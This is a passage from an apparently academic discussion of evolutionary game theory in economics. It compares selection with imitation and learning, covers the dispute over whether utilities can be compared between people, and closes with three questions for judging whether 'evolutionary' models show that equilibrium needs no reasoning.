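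The hunters could imitate instead of calculating, but this can reverse the prediction. With two strategies, the mathematics of Kandori and colleagues requires only that the better one against the current population gains users, which some kinds of imitation could achieve. But Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega Redondo showed in 1996 that if people meet in random pairs and copy the strategy with the highest average payoff they have just seen, a large population spends nearly all its time at the more rewarding equilibrium.

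For example, suppose two of the ten hunters hunt stag by mistake, and chance pairs them with each other. They get 5 each while everyone else gets 3, so next year all ten hunt stag. Two such mistakes are enough to leave the hare equilibrium, but leaving the stag equilibrium takes at least three, because with only two hare hunters the eight stag hunters still average at least 3.75, more than the 3 from hare. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends almost all its time hunting stag. The game and the mistakes are the same as before, so the difference comes from whether people respond to the expected payoff or to what somebody happened to earn.

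### What makes a process evolutionary

Alchian distinguished between individuals who adapt to their environment by changing what they do and an environment that "adopts" those whose behaviour already suits it. A manager who copies a successful rival adapts, while the travellers who happened to take the road with petrol were adopted. His theory includes both processes, so calling all of it natural selection hides how much its managers may have to think.

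Jack Vromen's 1995 book *Economic Evolution* treats selection and adaptive learning as separate mechanisms. The difference affects how quickly economists can expect a wrong price to be corrected. When the cost of a loaf fell from 6 to 3, the mark-up bakers set the wrong price. Many may correct it within months if they learn, but if only selection operates, the wrong price persists until they have lost their market share, which may take decades. Vromen (2014), in *Competition as an evolutionary process*, argues that if any part of Friedman's 1953 account is meant realistically, it is the belief that selection operates in competitive markets rather than the belief that the profit motive overrides all others.

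*Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie* (Lagueux, 1998) is stricter about what counts as Darwinian selection. In its example, a university examines many candidates for a few posts and hires those with the best results. An outsider is surprised at how clever the new staff are. The candidates competed and the best were selected, but Darwin's theory isn't needed to explain the result, because the candidates tried to do well and the committee tried to pick the best. Darwin's theory was new because it explained how good adaptation could arise without anybody aiming at it.

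In a market, nobody aims at the overall result, but businessmen still aim at profit. Lagueux therefore finds the usual economic account closer to Lamarck's theory than to Darwin's. Lamarck thought that giraffes had long necks because their ancestors kept stretching. Lagueux concludes that economists must explain businessmen's success either by sensible decisions or by selection, and that if selection explains it, they don't need to assume the decisions were sensible.

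This is right about any one success, but an industry can change through selection and managers' decisions at the same time. Suppose 50 firms use ten workers each and 50 use six, so the average is eight. After a wage rise, ten of the larger firms close and another ten switch to using six workers. The average falls to 7.33. Selection through closures accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the fall, depending on whether we count the closures before or after the switches. The managers' decisions to switch account for the rest. An economist with records of individual firms can measure both parts and need not choose one explanation for the whole industry.

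Robert Sugden made a related complaint in 2001 about what he called the evolutionary turn in game theory. He argued that economists had adopted the biologists' mathematics without fully giving up the rational-choice thinking it was supposed to replace.

Mailath defends a looser use of the word. He holds that evolutionary models assume only that "apparently successful behavior increases its representation in the population", and are not meant to describe in detail how people learn. Successful behaviour can spread through market competition or because people imitate it, and the same theorems hold in both cases.

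This is a convincing defence of the mathematics, because the proof that a converging path ends at a Nash equilibrium uses only growth rates, regardless of what causes them. But that generality also means the theorem can't support the claim that nobody reasoned, since calculation is one of the things that can make successful behaviour spread.

Mailath's argument for expecting equilibrium relies on reasoning. He says that in any sensible model of social learning, behaviour can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else some agent could do better by changing strategy and "should eventually figure this out". He adds in a note that the agent must be able to think of the better strategy. This argument applies to intelligent people with time to think. In a population of traders with fixed habits, a missing strategy has to arrive as a mutant.

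He also warns that the usual models suit only large populations. In a small group, people would notice that their own behaviour affects what others do later, and imitation would then be a poor strategy.

### Fitness, utility and comparing people

When biologists adopted game theory, they changed what its payoffs mean. *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) traces how the theory moved from economics to biology and back. In 1972 Maynard Smith wrote of a "logical similarity" between the role of human reason in conflicts between people and the role of natural selection in fights between animals. He took mainly the table of payoffs from game theory and developed his own idea of a solution. About twenty years later, economists adopted the biologists' version of the theory. Grüne-Yanoff finds that biologists try to connect their models to particular empirical cases,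 while economists use theirs more to explore concepts and possible explanations.

In biology a payoff is a contribution to fitness, and we can compare two animals by counting their offspring. In economics a payoff is usually a utility, a number that represents how a person ranks outcomes, including risky ones. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's choices. It doesn't change the Nash equilibria either, because each person compares only their own payoffs.

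Imitation, however, depends on comparing different people's utilities. Suppose Ann's strategy gives her a utility of 4 and Bob's gives him 6. Under proportional imitation, Ann may copy Bob. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but she then has 40 to Bob's 6, so Bob may copy her instead. The population average in the replicator equation has the same problem because it adds up different people's payoffs.

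In a second article in 2011, Grüne-Yanoff presented this as a dilemma for social scientists who want to describe their models as models of natural selection. People rarely pass on their strategies by having children, so the biological interpretation seldom applies. If strategies spread by imitation instead, payoffs must be comparable between people. Social scientists can avoid the comparison by having people learn only from their own payoffs, but then the model no longer describes natural selection.

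Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, is unconvinced by the argument, as it stands, that evolution makes utilities comparable. Some philosophers have suggested that it does, because all humans belong to one species and their utility functions should have a similar structure.

The dilemma is less serious for firms, because bakeries' profits can be compared in money. A baker can copy a richer rival without knowing how happy the rival is. But any equilibrium this imitation leads to is an equilibrium in money. If bolder traders earn more but hate their work, imitators who see only the money may all become bold and miserable, and any of them might prefer to change back.

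Another option is to redefine payoff as cultural fitness, the rate at which other people take up a behaviour. Potochnik, in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, thinks the usual contrast between intelligent agents and evolved traits exaggerates the gap between human behaviour and the products of natural selection. A model with cultural fitness can cover cases in between. But it also makes "higher payoffs spread" true by definition, which is a weakness for our purposes. Suppose bold bargaining is noisy and memorable, so apprentices copy it even where it earns less money than caution. Boldness then has higher cultural fitness, and a population of bold traders may be in equilibrium by that measure even though each of them could earn more by being cautious.

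### Three questions to ask of an "evolutionary" model

We can tell whether a model supports the claim that equilibrium needs no reasoning by asking what carries over from one period to the next, what the payoff measures, and who compares strategies.

| Case | What carries over | What the payoff measures | Who compares strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish that produce the rarer sex | genes | number of grandchildren | nobody |
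| firms that keep their methods until they close | a way of producing | profit that the firm reinvests | nobody |
| traders who leave when dissatisfied and copy at random | a way of bargaining | the trader's own earnings | nobody |
| Cross learners | one person's tendencies | that person's own reward | nobody |
| proportional imitators | a way of bargaining | earnings that others can see | the imitator |
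| hunters who choose best responses | a memory of what others did | known payoffs from each choice | every hunter |

In selection in the strict sense, individuals keep their strategies and only the number of individuals using each strategy changes. If individuals change their own strategies, the process is learning, even when the replicator equation describes it.

The answer to the second question determines which game the equilibrium belongs to. The fish reach an equilibrium of a game in which payoffs are counted in grandchildren, and the imitators reach one of a game in which payoffs are visible earnings. Neither result shows that individuals get what they want.

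The third question matters most for the claim about reasoning, and its answer doesn't follow from the answer to the first. Cross learners are not undergoing selection, but they never compare two strategies, so they are good evidence that equilibrium can arise without calculation. Proportional imitators compare only two payoffs at a time and need no theory of what others will do. The hunters have to work out a best response, which the selection argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

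Sometimes someone outside the population makes the comparison. Suppose bakers never change their methods, and a bank lends only to those whose methods it expects to be most profitable. The good methods spread without any baker having to think about why. As in strict selection, a way of baking carries over, but the loan officer has compared the methods and predicted their profits, much like Lagueux's hiring committee. If the officer predicts badly, the wrong methods spread.
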